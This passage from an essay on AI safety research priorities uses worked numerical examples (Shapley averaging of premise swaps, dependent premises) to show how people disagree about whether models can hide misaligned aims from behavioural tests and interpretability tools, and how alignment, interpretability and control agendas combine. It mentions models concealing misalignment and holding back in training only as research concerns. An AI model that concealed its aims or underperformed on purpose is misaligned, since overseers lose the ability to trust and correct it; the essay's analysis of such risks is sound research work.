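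The effect of swapping a premise depends on the order of the swaps, so the fair approach is to average over the possible orders. Hidden aims then explain (0.12 + 0.04) ÷ 2, or 0.08, and the tools explain (0.24 + 0.32) ÷ 2, or 0.28, which together make up the full gap of 0.36. Game theorists use the same averaging, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain between the people who produced it. Five premises would have 120 possible orders, which software could work through instantly.

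Ada and Ben differ twice as much about the tools as about hidden aims (0.4 compared with 0.2), but their difference over the tools accounts for three and a half times as much of their overall disagreement. They should therefore spend their time on the tools. If Ada keeps her estimate for the tools and goes no further than Ben's number on hidden aims, discussing whether models can hide their aims could lower her overall estimate only from 0.48 to 0.36.

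If the premises aren't independent, the third row can't be calculated from the first two alone. Ada's chance that both premises hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and Ben's anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the gap could be as small as 0.2 or as large as 0.6. Ada and Ben must each also estimate the chance that the tools will be reliable *if* behaviour can hide bad aims.

Suppose Ada and Ben both believe that companies will pay for reliable tools only if models can fool behavioural tests. Then the tools never become reliable unless the hidden-aims premise is true, so the chance that both premises are true is just the chance of reliable tools, which is 0.6 for Ada and 0.2 for Ben. Swapping their numbers for hidden aims changes nothing, whether we do it before or after swapping their numbers for the tools. Their disagreement about the tools therefore accounts for the whole gap, which is now 0.40.

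Dependence between premises can also create a disagreement between people who agree about every box. Suppose Ben comes to accept both of Ada's numbers, 0.8 and 0.6. Ada still thinks the premises are independent and gets 0.48. Ben thinks a model that can fool the tests may fool the tools as well. He gives the tools an even chance of being reliable if the model can fool the tests and treats them as certain to be reliable if it can't, which still averages 0.6. His answer is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Swapping the numbers in the boxes won't explain the remaining 0.08, because Ada and Ben disagree about the connection between the boxes. Adding "a model that can fool behavioural tests can also fool the tools" as a separate premise would make that disagreement visible on the map.

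This matters in practice for Anthropic's first claim, because if models could conceal misalignment, Anthropic would have to raise several of its estimates together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two factors in a risk estimate are each 5% if models can't conceal misalignment and 50% if they can, and that there is a 5% chance they can. Each factor averages 7.25%, and multiplying the averages gives about 0.5%. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives about 1.5%, nearly three times as much. A map that showed the two factors as independent would hide most of the risk and make the claim about covert capabilities look less important than it is.

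The swap test also assumes that a person could adopt someone else's number for one premise without changing anything else. It identifies the premise that accounts for the gap today, but it doesn't show whether any evidence could change either person's mind about that premise. Finding that out requires conditional forecasts like those the Forecasting Research Institute collected.

### What the map leaves out

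Mapping the agendas as three rival trees makes them look more separate than they are. The debate sketch is a case for scalable oversight, but it depends on both interpretability and control. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new ways of looking inside models will be needed to show that a model isn't holding back in training. They also assume a secure, limited setting in which a few errors can't do much harm, and they acknowledge that it's debatable whether their case is one of alignment, control or a combination.

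Google DeepMind's technical safety plan of April 2025 also combines the three. Better oversight and training are meant to produce a model with good aims, while monitoring and access limits are meant to reduce the harm if that fails. Interpretability is meant to make both more effective. Nanda's idea of a portfolio of methods is similar.

How the agendas fit together affects which one the next researcher should join. If a safety argument needs both interpretability and oversight to succeed, progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that interpretability has a 50% chance of success. Raising that to 60% adds 5 percentage points to the chance that both succeed if oversight has a 50% chance, and 9 points if oversight has a 90% chance. Someone who is optimistic about oversight could therefore have *more* reason to fund interpretability.

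The reverse holds when the agendas back each other up. If outer safeguards already stop 90% of the harm, a second layer can prevent at most the remaining 10%. Two people could agree about each agenda's prospects but rank them differently because one thinks of the agendas as links in a chain and the other as layers of protection, and the map has no box for this difference. The best answer could also be a division of effort that changes as each field grows. The phrase "the next unit" allows for that, but a map drawn once doesn't record it.

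Some reasons for choosing an agenda don't depend on its prospects. Amodei recommends interpretability to academics and independent researchers partly because they can do much of it without huge computing resources. He recommends it to neuroscientists because they can collect data much more easily from artificial networks than from biological ones, and can apply some of the conclusions to neuroscience. These are good reasons, but they apply to particular people. A neuroscientist and a security engineer could accept every premise on the map, with the same probabilities, and still be right to choose interpretability and control respectively, because each is deciding where their own next year of work would do the most good.

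Employers and funders can also influence which agenda a researcher favours. Amodei's essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, and he says the company hopes the team's results will give it a commercial advantage. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher who takes one of those jobs gains a reason to favour interpretability that isn't on the map. Before asking this researcher for probabilities, a mapmaker could ask what they would work on if every agenda offered the same job. If they name a different agenda, the premises on the map don't explain their choice.
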